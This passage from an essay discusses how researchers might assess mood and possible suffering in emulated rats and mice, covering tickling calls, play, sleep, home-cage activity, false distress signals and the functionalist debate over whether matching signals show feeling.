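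**Tickling.** A tickled rat has to feel the hand, so the emulation needs touch sensors on the trunk and the pathway that carries their signals to the brain. Without simulated skin, researchers could activate the touch neurons directly, much as Eon Systems uses virtual dust to activate neurons in a fly's antennae. A program could tickle every rat identically, which no human handler can do. Hayashi and colleagues' living rats seemed to learn to enjoy tickling. An emulated rat that called as much on its first day as on its tenth probably wouldn't be learning this.

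**Play.** Wrestling is hard to simulate because two flexible bodies keep pushing on each other. A controller trained on videos of play could supply most of the movements in place of the emulated brain. Whether the rat approaches its partner and how it responds to an attack are more likely to depend on the brain than how it pins its partner. A programmed partner that accepts every invitation could make a reluctant rat look playful, so it would be better to use two emulated rats. The deeper brain regions matter more than the cortex, since living rats can play without a cortex.

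**Sleep.** Researchers could score sleep from simulated neurons without a movement controller, using motor neuron output in place of muscle activity to separate REM sleep from waking. But the circuits have to switch between states by themselves, and a network without spontaneous activity can't do that. Stress hormones and body temperature also affect REM sleep, so the emulation probably needs some body chemistry even without simulated limbs. Linssen and Koene warn that overly long time steps can make neurons fire together artificially. Slow waves in sleep also come from neurons firing together, so this error might make an emulation look more deeply asleep than it is.

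Sleep also takes a long time to record. If an emulation ran at a hundredth of real speed, a two-minute tickling session would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, but recording sleep for a week before and a week after a change in housing would take almost four years. Operators may not want to let the emulated animal sleep at all. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that emulates a human brain and keeps resetting it to an earlier, alert state because running it while it sleeps is costly. Doing this to an emulated mouse would remove the sleep measure and erase any mood that had developed since the state was saved.

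**Home-cage behavior.** A living mouse moves around its cage because it is hungry, cold, curious or looking for company. An emulated mouse has these motives only if someone has simulated them, and its speed depends heavily on the controller that moves its body. Low activity could therefore result from low mood, a controller that produces slow movement, or an empty cage.

Waking inactivity could be easier to measure in an emulated mouse than in a living one. Cameras have trouble seeing whether a living mouse's eyes are open, but researchers could check whether an emulated brain is awake and sending no movement commands. This would also distinguish a mouse that isn't trying to move from one whose controller has failed. It wouldn't distinguish low mood from boredom, which is a concern because a virtual cage may be more barren than any real one.

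### Rat evidence and mouse emulations

The first emulated mammal is more likely to be a mouse than a rat. Zanichelli and colleagues devote a chapter to the mouse and mention the rat only among species they didn't cover. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* describes mice as the latest frontier in mapping brain wiring. Dueweke reports for the Allen Institute that the team behind the simulated mouse cortex hopes to build whole-brain models eventually. But current mapping projects aim for only 10 cubic millimeters, or 2% to 3% of a mouse's brain.

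The measures that come closest to showing enjoyment are harder to use in mice. The evidence linking calls to preference during tickling comes from rats, mouse calls don't divide neatly into good and bad, and mice seldom play-fight. Mice don't normally give 22 kHz calls, so the absence of these calls in an emulated mouse wouldn't be evidence about its mood. The best evidence on REM sleep and waking inactivity comes from mice, but both measures are better at detecting bad conditions than good ones.

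Researchers could reduce the gap before anyone emulates a mouse by using the affective bias test to find events that living mice enjoy, then looking for calls or neural activity that increase with the strength of the preference. That would be much easier than waiting for an emulated rat, and the results would help living mice too.

### Silent suffering and false distress

An emulated animal could be in a bad state and have no working output that would show it. It might have no larynx, or a controller trained only on data from healthy, active mice. Even a complete emulation might be silent near a predator, because threats can suppress calling. A quiet recording from an emulation is weaker evidence of well-being than the same recording from a living animal. Silence from an output is not evidence of well-being unless someone has shown that the output works.

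The risk may be greatest while builders are still adjusting the model. In Bradley and Saad's story, the emulation is at first too incoherent to have clear beliefs or desires, and later passes through states like dreaming or psychosis in which it plausibly has emotions. Linssen and Koene suggest that cheaper, less accurate emulations of people could have mental disorders that don't exist in nature. Measures developed in healthy rodents might miss such states. The same concern applies to scrambled networks, especially after mild shuffles that leave most of the brain's organization intact. Researchers should therefore keep those runs short.

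The opposite error occurs when an emulated animal looks distressed but isn't in a bad state. A controller trained on recordings of injured mice could make the body hunch and limp regardless of what the brain was doing. Brain models can also produce false alarms. In one of Muñoz Arias's fly models, a rotating visual pattern triggered the escape signal in 18 of 20 runs, and some networks with shuffled synapse counts produced the signal when no threat was present.

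Researchers need much stronger evidence to claim that a drug improves an emulated mouse's mood than to pause a run. Pausing has little downside and stops any suffering at once, so a possible sign of distress that nobody has yet traced to the controller is reason enough to pause and investigate. If researchers accept a claim about a drug, living animals and patients might later receive it.

### Whether a matching signal shows feeling

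An emulated rat could pass every check. It could call more when tickled, prefer the cue it learned about after tickling, and have the right midbrain activity. A skeptic could still object that all of this is computation, and that a simulated bad mood may not feel like anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behavior it produces. On this view, pain, unlike a storm, is a pattern of causes and effects, which a computer can have as well as a brain. They therefore hold that an emulated rat is in a bad mood if its state has the same causes and effects as a living rat's bad mood.

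The functionalist reply depends on how closely the emulation matches the animal, so the checks matter even to a convinced functionalist. The reply doesn't support inferring distress from behavior that a trained controller adds, because the causes inside the controller aren't those inside a rat. It also leaves open how much detail has to match. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation relative to a chosen level of detail, and a model could reproduce every connection between neurons while leaving out chemistry that feeling depends on. No result from these measures should change the mind of someone who thinks feeling requires living tissue, as Mandelbaum's objection suggests it might.

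Researchers can't observe feelings directly in living rats. They infer them partly because rats and people share ancestors, brain structures and responses to drugs. An emulation copied from a rat's brain keeps much of this similarity but isn't made of living tissue. Its behavior is weaker evidence if its builders trained it to act like a rat, because it would act like one whether or not it felt anything. Signals that nobody trained it to produce, such as the drop in midbrain activity on a bright platform, are better evidence that it is in the same functional state as a living rat. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement on which mental capacities give an emulation moral status, so even if its signals matched a living rat's perfectly, people would have to decide how to treat it while still unsure whether it feels anything.
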